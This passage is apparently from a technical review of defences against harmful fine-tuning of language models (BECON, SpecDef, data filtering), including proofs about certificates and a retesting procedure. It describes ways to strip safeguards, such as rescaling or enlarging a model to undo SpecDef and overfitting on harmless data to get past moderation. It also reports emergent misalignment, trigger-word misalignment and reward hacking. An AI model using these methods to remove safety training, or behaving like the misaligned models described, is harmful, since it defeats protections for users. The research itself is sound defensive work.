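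$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3T}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*\big) - c\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{3(T-1-i)}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\|^2,$$

where $c$ is at most $\eta$. (The printed sum leaves out the gradient at the starting point. Without that term, the bound would be false for the one-step example.) The bound is high only if the condition number is large and the gradients stay small.

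A simpler version of the bound assumes a convex loss. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ then lowers the loss by at most $\eta$ times the squared length of the gradient. If that length never exceeds $G$, lowering the loss by $\Delta$ takes at least $\Delta/(\eta G^2)$ steps. With $\Delta = 3$, $G = 10$ and $\eta = 0.001$, that is 30 steps. But the attacker chooses $\eta$, and the defender has to know $G$ for the whole run, not just at release.

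Small gradients usually mean that training is nearly finished. On a convex loss with smallest curvature $\sigma_{\min}$, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2/(2\sigma_{\min})$. A defender who wants small gradients while the loss is still far above its minimum therefore needs very low curvature in some direction.

Nguyen and colleagues built a defence called BECON on this idea. During safety training, BECON estimates how much one short step on harmful data would lower the harmful loss, and penalizes that drop. Other terms in the training objective raise an estimate of the condition number. To test each part, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them mathematics problems and 20% harmful.

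| Added to ordinary safety training | Harmful answers | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Condition-number terms | 20.1% | 15.0% |
| Plateau term | 10.4% | 15.1% |
| Both (BECON) | 3.7% | 15.4% |

The plateau term accounted for most of the effect. However, the condition-number terms use a rough estimate based on the largest and smallest gradients among small batches of harmful data. Raising the largest gradient works against a plateau, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

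With mixed data of this kind, BECON gave the lowest rate of harmful answers in eight of nine combinations of model and task. It was much weaker against an attacker who trained only on harmful data. The rate of harmful answers was then 1.0% after five passes through the data, 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100, compared with about 55% at that point for models defended with TAR and RepNoise. Raising the learning rate fivefold increased the rate of harmful answers from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. BECON also lowered the model's scores on two general tests by between three and five percentage points.

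### SpecDef: more curvature, same outputs

Rosati and colleagues' own defence, SpecDef, raises curvature directly. In the two-weight network $f(x) = w_2w_1x$, for example, the curvature of the squared-error loss along $w_2$ is $w_1^2$ on a training example with input 1. Rescaling the weights from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01), as before, preserves the function but raises this curvature from 1 to 10,000, so any step size above about 0.0002 is unstable. The step of 0.1 that earlier took this network's multiplier from 1 to −99 was 500 times that limit.

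For deep networks, Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix times factors that depend on the surrounding layers. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a number $\alpha$ and compensates for the change elsewhere in the model. Treating ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds. Scores on general tests changed by at most about one point, even with $\alpha$ at one billion.

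The aim is to leave the attacker with no usable step size. Many language models stop learning below a step size of about $10^{-6}$, because the gradient updates have no numerical effect. If high curvature makes every larger step unstable, ordinary training will either make no progress or wreck the model.

This happened in the tests once $\alpha$ was large enough. One test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which an earlier method had suppressed hazardous biology knowledge. With $\alpha$ at 2,500 or more, all three runs diverged (the model's perplexity doubled) at each of the five step sizes. Harmful fine-tuning was harder to block, and every run diverged at every step size only when $\alpha$ reached one million. For low-rank fine-tuning of gpt-oss-20b, an $\alpha$ of 10,000 was enough. Rosati and colleagues also tried three optimizers designed to cope with uneven curvature. The most successful,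 Muon, failed in every run once $\alpha$ reached 100,000.

A small multiplier can help the attacker. Harmful fine-tuning at the smallest step size took an average of 293 steps on the unmodified model. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, runs ended after an average of 33 steps with a mean harmfulness score of 67%, although at least one of the three diverged. The change that raises curvature also enlarges some gradients, so training speeds up until it becomes unstable. Nguyen and colleagues identified this weakness in relying on curvature alone.

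The theorem guarantees high curvature, but not a recovery time. Rosati and colleagues infer the slowdown from the classical rates, which give a sufficient number of steps rather than a minimum. They found the collapse of training experimentally, with the step sizes and optimizers they tried.

### The price of undoing it

Rosati and colleagues' theorem about undoing their defence also gives an increase in model size that is enough to undo it. If the largest singular value in the defended model's weight matrices is $M$, an informed attacker can reduce it to $M^{1/k}$, without changing the outputs, by making the model about $k$ times as large.

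If $M$ is 10,000, a model twice the size reduces it to 100, a model three times the size to about 22, and a model four times the size to 10. The defender can respond by squaring $M$ to 100 million, but this only doubles the model size the attacker needs to reach 10, from four times the size to eight.

A companion theorem extends the limit beyond SpecDef. It shows that if inputs are bounded and activation functions don't amplify their inputs much, a defence that keeps the outputs fixed can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, which exposes it to the same attack. Rosati and colleagues also say that any method that lengthens training on unsafe data is vulnerable in this way. The theorem doesn't support this broader claim, because a method could also lengthen training by changing what the model has learned.

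In a test on the model with 360 million weights, the attacker needed about 4, 6 and 10 times as many weights as the defended model to undo multipliers of 100,000, one million and ten million. The number of weights needed grew somewhat faster than the simple formula predicts. Still, making the multiplier 100 times larger increased that number by a factor of only two and a half. Rosati and colleagues accept that such a requirement would deter attackers with little skill or money but not a state.

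### Leaving the knowledge out

A defender can instead try to ensure that the model has no dangerous knowledge to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and used less than 1% as much computation as training.

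The argument for filtering is that fine-tuning can quickly bring back knowledge a model has learned not to show, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time. Results from O'Brien and colleagues fit this argument. They fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biology papers, for around 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards added after pre-training, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a leading method for suppressing knowledge. So for the accidental updates that a hospital or school might make, filtering looks much safer than suppression.

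Filtering also means that an attacker needs good training data, which may be scarce. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands more. But they report that the datasets and tests they drew their own attack data from cost more than $200,000, and those cover a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous material.

The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding Circuit Breaking blocked this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and such passages together. Filtering also seems to work better against precise knowledge than against general tendencies, such as a willingness to produce abuse, which a model can learn without any particular set of facts.

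### Why zero information is not a certificate

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that a model containing no information about a dangerous subject need not take long to relearn it. Their proof uses a standard measure called mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent.

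Their counterexample has one relevant weight, $a$. The input $X$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the attacker wants the answer $Y = X$, and the model computes $aX$. At release $a = 0$, so the output is always zero and carries no information about $Y$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$. One gradient step of size 1 brings it to zero, as in the earlier one-weight example.

The example also covers filtering. Suppose a second weight handles a useful task, and only that weight is trained, on harmless data. The released weights are then independent of the harmful data, but the model is still one step away from the harmful task. Any certificate that depends only on mutual information must hold for this model too, so when that information is zero, the certificate cannot guarantee more than one step.

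Zero information is also compatible with no recovery at all. If the model computes $abX$, its output is zero at both $(a, b) = (0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. One gradient step of size 1 from $(0, 1)$ gives a perfect answer. At $(0, 0)$ both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never moves the weights, though an attacker could set them by hand.

A similar problem affects any measure that stays the same when the model is rescaled without changing its function. A certificate based on such a measure must give every rescaled version the same bound, so the bound can't exceed the shortest recovery time among those versions.

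Rosati and colleagues illustrated this with a frozen language model of about 160 million weights and a new layer that released no information about the topic of a news article. They multiplied the layer's fixed input weights by a scale $s$. Recovery typically took one step at $s = 1$ and 306 steps at $s = 0.02$. At $s = 0.01$, no run succeeded within 500 steps. But an attacker can reproduce the original training run exactly by dividing the step size by $s^2$, which makes it 10,000 times as large at $s = 0.01$.

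The information left in the weights doesn't determine recovery time either. In another one-weight case, later harmless training weakens the effect of a harmful example without erasing it, since the example's label can still be read from the sign of the weight. Relearning takes longer the earlier the example appeared, but the difference is at most one step if the attacker uses the same step size as the original training.

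### The rescaling test on Deep Ignorance

Rosati and colleagues then tested released models from *Deep Ignorance*. They compared a strongly filtered model with the unfiltered one, before and after function-preserving rescaling. They attacked the models by training all the weights on 1,172 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, in 293 updates at one learning rate. The table gives averages over three runs that differed only in question order.

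| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on 100 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The paper's introduction draws a sweeping conclusion from this, calling the earlier results on tamper resistance "simply artifacts of the parameterization" and suggesting that filtering may have little or no effect once one allows for rescaling. Later passages are more careful, restricting the conclusion to "these runs and budget" and describing the result as a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering.

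The evidence supports the careful version of the claim. The matching accuracies of 69.3% and 68.9% were measured on questions the models had just trained on, so they partly reflect memory. On new questions, rescaling narrowed the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0. There were only 100 new questions, so each of those scores has a standard error of about 5 points. The spread across the three runs doesn't reflect this error, because every run used the same 100 questions.

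The comparison was also uneven. Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, which might also have learned faster if sped up. By their own argument about certificates, a fair test would compare the fastest version of each model. They also used one learning rate and a short training run on exam questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used a long run on scientific papers.

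Some of the filtered model's improvement may come from learning to spot likely answers rather than learning biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so they removed questions that models could guess from the answers alone. Rosati and colleagues, however, drew their questions from the full set.

The experiment shows that recovery speed at one setting is a poor measure of what filtering achieved. The unfiltered model looked more resistant than the ordinary filtered model because rescaling had slowed it down. It took a median of 225 updates to reach 60% on the training questions, compared with 150 for the filtered model.

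O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026. The nearest thing to new evidence is *DETER* (2026), in which Glarou and Jaggi treat filtering as the stronger starting point and try to improve on it. They trained models from scratch, with medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most strongly medical documents, then used some of them in occasional steps that raised the model's loss on medical text.

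At about one billion weights, fine-tuning needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone. The larger figure is still only about 0.01% of the data used to train the model. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from about 3 times at the smallest size to 20 times at the largest. Glarou and Jaggi let the attacker use the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest against each model, which makes the comparison fairer than a test at one setting. But their evidence is experimental, so it provides no bound for other attacks, including those that rescale the model first.

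### What each proof assumes about the attacker

Each restriction on the attacker makes resistance easier to prove but makes the proof less useful. Proving that no certificate exists requires only one successful attacker.

| Result | What it establishes | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Conditions under which a linear model counts as immunized | Trains only a linear layer, by gradient descent, on features left as released |
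| Nguyen and colleagues | A lower bound on the remaining loss, given the gradients along the way | Uses all the data at every step, with a stable step size, on a loss that curves upward in every direction |
| Rosati and colleagues, SpecDef | A lower bound on curvature at release | Trains the weights as released, and can't afford to distil the model or train a new one |
| Rosati and colleagues, limit theorem | An upper bound on the cost of removing the extra curvature | Understands the defence and can run a larger model |
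| Rosati and colleagues, mutual information | No certificate above one step from zero information alone | May use plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 |

The assumption in the first row is easy to violate. Someone with the weights can ignore the extractor and train directly on the inputs, which is the baseline in Zheng and colleagues' definition. The harmful task is then as easy as it was before immunization.

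The second row fits real language models poorly, because their losses don't curve upward in every direction and real training uses small batches. Nguyen and colleagues leave the extension to small batches for future work.

Some defences work only if the attacker cannot remove a part added to the model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) inserts an extra layer near the end of the network and assumes that nobody can remove the protected component with negligible effort. It suggests merging the safeguard with neighbouring computations so that removing it would require rebuilding or retraining part of the model. The strength of the defence then depends on how much work that takes, which needs separate evidence.

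None of the five results limits the attacker's data, although scarce data may be the main obstacle that filtering creates. A bound on the number of examples would measure that obstacle better than a bound on training steps, but it would have to account for related material that the filter left in. The five results also give no lower bound against an attacker who edits the weights directly, without training.

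## What to measure again after a real update

A claim that a model is robust to updates applies to the weights that were tested. If a hospital applies an update from the set $U$ to those weights, the claim implies that the resulting model is safe. It doesn't cover the hospital's next update, because that update starts from different weights.

### Why robustness claims do not add up

Suppose a developer proves that a model is safe everywhere within a distance of 1.0 from its original weights $\theta$, and an update moves it 0.4, to $\theta'$. For any further update $\Delta$, the triangle inequality gives

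$$\|\theta' + \Delta - \theta\| \le 0.4 + \|\Delta\|,$$

so the proof guarantees safety only if the second update is no longer than 0.6. A longer one might still be safe. An update of 0.7 leaves the model 1.1 from the original if it continues in the same direction, about 0.8 if it turns at a right angle, and 0.3 if it goes straight back.

A company that receives only the updated model can't measure how far that model has already moved from the original. Three companies in a row could each move the model by 0.4, well within the limit, and leave it 1.2 from where it started.

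The same problem arises for other update sets. Two updates in a row produce $u_2(u_1(\theta))$, and robustness to $U$ covers this result only if $U$ also contains the combined update. Some sets do contain it. For example, rounding every weight to the same fixed grid twice has the same effect as rounding once. But two rank-8 changes can add up to a rank-16 change, which a claim about rank-8 changes doesn't cover.

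For a robustness claim to remain valid after each update without new measurements, the developer would need a region $R$ of safe weights such that any update in $U$ applied to weights in $R$ keeps them in $R$. Any sequence of these updates that started in $R$ would then end there. A ball around the original weights isn't such a region if $U$ allows moves of a fixed length in any direction, because an update could move weights near the edge out of the ball.

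A budget of training steps is used up in a similar way. Suppose every run in a stated family of attacks needs more than 300 steps to make a model harmful. After 120 steps, such a run still needs more than 180. But if a customer trains the model for 120 steps on legal contracts and an attacker then takes over, the combined run may not belong to the family, in which case the bound doesn't apply. The harmless steps may even have brought the model closer to being harmful, as when training on unrelated material largely restored the knowledge that TAR had suppressed.

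Repeating the safety tests shows how the updated model behaves now. Any new claim that it is robust to further updates requires new trials, in which the evaluator updates copies of it and tests them. A hospital that will never train its model again, for example, needs only the safety tests.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular harmless datasets. Both models became less safe, though the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. The researchers suggested that a model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may weaken its training to refuse.

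Later work found that a model's safety after fine-tuning depends heavily on which harmless examples are used. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on different parts of two instruction collections, Alpaca and Dolly. GPT-4 then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives average scores over three runs.

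| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole collection | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 statistical outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The random examples are a good control because they came from the same collections as the outliers and in the same number. They did almost no damage, so someone who samples from a broad collection is unlikely to pick a set as harmful as the outliers. A small, specialised dataset could be riskier, but the experiment didn't test one.

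Guan and colleagues also found that much of the harm persisted after further training on 2,000 ordinary examples or 2,000 clinical questions, so a customer who buys a damaged model can't count on later harmless training to repair it.

Screening the data isn't enough either. In *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) fine-tuned ten models on only ten harmless questions, deliberately making them overfit. Harmful requests then succeeded 94.8% of the time on average. Without the overfitting, the success rate was often close to zero. A moderation model had given the examples the lowest possible harm score, so a provider that checked only their content would miss the attack. An ordinary customer would be unlikely to repeat it by accident.

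In other experiments, fine-tuning did not reduce safety. As a control in *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, using a low-rank method for 250 steps. In a single run, the model's mean harmfulness on 520 requests was 1.01 before fine-tuning and 1.00 after. But 100 Alpaca examples seriously damaged safety in the earlier experiments by Guo and colleagues, which used full fine-tuning on a version of the same model with extra safety training.

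Published figures are a poor guide to the damage a particular dataset will do. Even for the same model and dataset, Llama-2 fine-tuned on all of Alpaca, Guan and colleagues report a harmfulness score of 1.38 and Xie and colleagues report 2.49. The two groups used different harmful requests and different judges.

### When the verdict depends on the test

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, with four low-rank settings for each model-dataset pair, and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge, flagged as harmful. For the four tasks with checkable answers, it shows the version of each model that did best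 on the task, since a customer would probably choose that one.

| Model | Before | School mathematics | Science reasoning | Yes/no reading questions | Multiple-choice science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 17.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 35.8 |

Most of the changes are small, and in five of the 16 cases the model became safer. The two largest increases in unsafe replies are probably misleading. After training on multiple-choice questions, the models often replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard flagged many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. These models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a different fault from giving harmful advice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety questions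 in the format the model will receive in use.

The result could also depend on when the model was tested. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and fell later, so a test after one pass would have made the model look more harmful than a test at the end.

Whether a model appeared safer or less safe after fine-tuning could depend on the test requests and the measure used. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another. When the smallest model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its share of harmful answers fell between the first and last training pass, while the share of requests it complied with rose. These two measures can disagree because a model can comply with a request by giving safe, general information.

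### Changes that refusal tests miss

Some updates leave refusals intact but damage other behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. In some, it said that AI should enslave humans. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

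Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. A model trained in the same way on secure code didn't develop it, so fine-tuning on code alone wasn't the cause. A model trained on the same insecure answers also didn't develop it when the training prompts asked for insecure code, for instance to use in teaching. They infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as the content.

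The misaligned models typically still refused openly harmful requests. An evaluator who reran only a refusal test could have found no change and released a model that gave violent advice in reply to innocent questions.

Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when the test questions resembled the training data in format, for example by asking for the answer as Python code. Some of their models looked normal until the questions took this form. They also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave misalignment in place but make it appear only when the context contains certain cues.

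Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights after every ten training steps to see whether training could stop before the damage began. The models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their alignment after about 40 steps, but they kept improving at the training task after that, so stopping at 40 steps would have meant giving up much of the training.

Harmful traits can also pass from one model to another through data that looks meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 produced sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. A company that trains on another model's outputs therefore needs to test the resulting model, even if it has screened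 the data carefully.

### Compression and reinforcement learning

Compression can weaken refusals without any new training data. In *Aligned but Fragile*, rounding the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to four bits raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10.7% to 21.0%. Also rounding the model's internal signals to four bits raised it to 25.7%. This second change goes beyond a weight update, but it still affects users. Average accuracy on general tests fell only from 67.8% to 65.3% after the first change, so a check of general ability might not have prompted a safety check.

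Safety training before compression helped. After 100 steps, the success rate was 9.0% with only the weights rounded to four bits and 14.7% with both weights and signals rounded. The additional stage that trains the model to withstand random noise lowered the second rate to 12.3% but left the first unchanged, and it added about 13% to the training time. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary safety training. Rounding raised the success rate even after that training, so the developer still had to test the compressed version.

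Evaluators have less to inspect in advance when an update uses reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own answers and the rewards they earn. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites reports of OpenAI's o1 reward hacking during training, meaning that it gained reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It also notes that some developers now let customers fine-tune models by reinforcement learning. Betley and colleagues cite later work in which reward hacking led to emergent misalignment.

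A behaviour that earns extra reward can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. Suppose a model cheats on a fraction $p$ of its tasks, and cheating earns a reward of 1 while honest work earns 0.6 on average. The average reward is then $0.6 + 0.4p$. If a score $z$ determines $p$ by the formula used earlier for refusals, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the slope of the average reward with respect to $z$ is

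$$0.4\,p(1-p).$$

This is close to zero while $p$ is small, so cheating increases slowly at first. If $p$ starts at 1% and reaches 50% after 1,000 small steps, it is only about 2% after 500 steps and 12% after 900. Real training is less regular, but the example shows why a test that finds little cheating halfway through a run doesn't replace a test at the end.

### Hostile prompts before and after fine-tuning

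Tests with ordinary requests don't measure how well a model resists people who try to trick it. For example, a filter might refuse any request that scores above 0.6, where the score is a weighted sum of two numbers that are always equal in ordinary requests. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then give every ordinary request the same score as weights of 3 and −2, so the request (1, 1) scores 1 with both. But if a hostile user can change each number by 0.1, they can lower that score to 0.9 with the first weights and to 0.5, which is below the threshold, with the second. An update from the first weights to the second would pass every test that uses ordinary requests, but it would make the filter easy to fool.

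Bach and colleagues measured both properties in Llama-3.1-8B before and after low-rank fine-tuning on the 15,000 examples in Dolly, and again after repairing the model. They sent it 382 harmful requests, first plainly and then with a known technique for getting past refusals.

| Version | Harmful answers to plain requests | Success of hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4% | 47.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 25.5% | 78.4% |
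| After repair | 3.0% | 63.0% |

The repair reversed about 93% of the increase for plain requests, but only half for hostile prompts. An evaluator who saw only the results for plain requests would have concluded that the model was nearly as safe as before.

This test used one technique on one model, and the evaluators didn't adapt it to each version, so a determined attacker would probably do better against all three. An old set of hostile prompts is useful for comparison, but some prompts work only against the weights they were designed for. If they fail after an update, the model may have become more robust, or the prompts may be out of date. The evaluator therefore also needs to search for new prompts, with equal effort on the original and updated models.

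### A procedure for retesting

The following steps assume that the evaluator has access to both versions of the model.

1. Before the update, save the original model, the test prompts, the settings for producing answers, and the exact version of the judge. Set a limit on the rate of harmful answers and on how much it may rise.
2. Apply the update and any compression, and test the exact version that users will get.
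3. Measure performance on the new task and on ordinary conversation. Read a sample of the answers to the safety prompts too, because an automatic judge can misread nonsense as harm.
4. Send both models the same harmful requests, drawn from at least two collections. Measure refusals and harmful content separately. Add harmless requests that sound dangerous, to find out whether the model now refuses too much.
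5. Ask both models open questions on subjects unrelated to the training, in ordinary language and in the format of the training data.
6. Repeat the saved hostile prompts, then search for new ones.
7. If anyone will update the model again, repeat the trials from $U$ on copies of the new version.

The settings in the first step can affect the comparison. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the randomness of sampling substantially changed safety scores. The evaluator should also withhold some prompts from whoever does the fine-tuning. Otherwise, the model may learn to refuse those requests but still comply with similar ones.

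The evaluator should stop the release if the harm rate exceeds either limit, or if even one answer gives usable help with the most serious category of harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon. If the results are too uncertain to rule out an unacceptable increase, the evaluator should test more prompts before anyone releases the model, because a difference may lack statistical significance only because the test was too small.

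### A drop from 97% to 94%

Suppose the original model refuses 97% of 500 harmful requests and the updated model refuses 94%. The refusal rate drops by only 3 percentage points, but the number of requests the model doesn't refuse doubles, from 15 to 30.

If each model received its own independent sample of 500 requests, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.97 \times 0.03}{500} + \frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{500}} \approx 0.013.$$

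The 95% interval for the drop is therefore about 0.4 to 5.6 points. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain. If the developer had set a limit of 2 points, the release should stop, because the true drop could be well above that.

Sending the same requests to both models usually gives a more precise answer. Suppose the 500 pairs of results look like this:

| | Updated model refuses | Updated model doesn't refuse |
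|---|---|---|
| Original model refuses | 468 | 17 |
| Original model doesn't refuse | 2 | 13 |

The totals are still 485 and 470 refusals. But only the 19 requests on which the models disagree affect the difference, and its standard error becomes

$$\frac{1}{500}\sqrt{17 + 2 - \frac{(17-2)^2}{500}} \approx 0.0086.$$

The 95% interval narrows to about 1.3 to 4.7 points. Pairing helps because both models fail on many of the same difficult requests, so those failures cancel out. If the two models failed independently, they would disagree on about 43 requests, and the interval would be as wide as before.

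The paired results also show which 17 requests the original model refused and the updated one didn't. If 12 of them concern medicines, the evaluator can examine that category next. Judging each category separately takes many more prompts, though. With 500 requests spread over 11 categories, each has about 45, and a category with no observed failures could still have a true failure rate of up to 6.4%, at 95% confidence.

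When a model samples its answers at random, it may refuse a prompt in one run and comply in the next without any update. Testing the original model twice shows how often this happens. If the evaluator samples several answers to each prompt, the calculation should use each prompt's average, because ten answers to one prompt provide less information than one answer to each of ten prompts.

### Constraining the update or repairing the model

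A company whose model fails these tests can change the training or repair the trained model. Mixing safety examples into the training data is among the easiest options. Guan and colleagues found that adding as few as five to their outlier data reduced harmfulness. Adding more examples from one collection reduced it further, but adding more from another sometimes raised it slightly. They suspect the collections differed because the first consists mostly of explicit refusals, while many answers in the second are merely neutral. A lower learning rate also reduced the damage.

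Other methods restrict how the weights change. AsFT, described earlier, penalizes movement away from the alignment direction during training. After low-rank training, Safe LoRA projects parts of the update onto that direction if they deviate too far from it. Both methods need the weights of an unaligned version of the model, which a customer may not have.

Yang and colleagues compared Safe LoRA and AsFT on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a news-classification task with between 0% and 20% harmful examples in the training data. On average, ordinary fine-tuning gave 21.5% unsafe answers and 83.3% accuracy on the task, Safe LoRA gave 6.8% and 81.0%, and AsFT gave 4.1% and 83.8%. When 20% of the data was harmful, the rate of unsafe answers was 20.0% with Safe LoRA and 6.0% with AsFT.

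Yang and colleagues developed AsFT, so an outside test would be stronger evidence than their own. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran such a test on Safe LoRA, and the results varied widely. On mathematics, the safest version of Llama-3.1-8B with Safe LoRA reduced harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%. Another version kept accuracy at 67.8% with 3.2% harmful answers. Safe LoRA improved both safety and accuracy for Qwen-3-4B on the same task, but made both worse for Qwen-3-8B trained on science questions.

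The repair by Bach and colleagues takes place after training, so it can help a company that didn't plan for the problem. It needs examples of harmful content and of the task to preserve, and an estimate of the curvature. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on mathematics problems from 72.4% to 76.5%, but also increased the loss on the fine-tuning data from 1.2 to 1.3. It made Qwen2.5-7B much more resistant to random changes in its weights, with a VISAGE score of 56.1 compared with 21.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. However, resistance to random changes is a weak guide to how a model will respond to further training.

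| Method | When it applies | What it preserved | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added safety examples | During training | Some safety, with as few as five examples | Depends on which examples the company adds |
| AsFT | During training | Task accuracy and most refusals | Needs an unaligned version and control of the training |
| Safe LoRA | After low-rank training | Safety in most cases tested | Needs an unaligned version; accuracy fell by up to 19 points |
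| Curvature-based repair | After training | General abilities and most plain refusals | Needs harmful examples; recovered only half the lost resistance to hostile prompts |

The studies used different models, data and judges, so the methods can't be ranked from the table. A company can compare the methods by applying each to copies of its own fine-tuned model, or to repeated training runs, and sending all the versions the same prompts. It then has to repeat the procedure from the second step on the version it chooses, because a repair is also an update.
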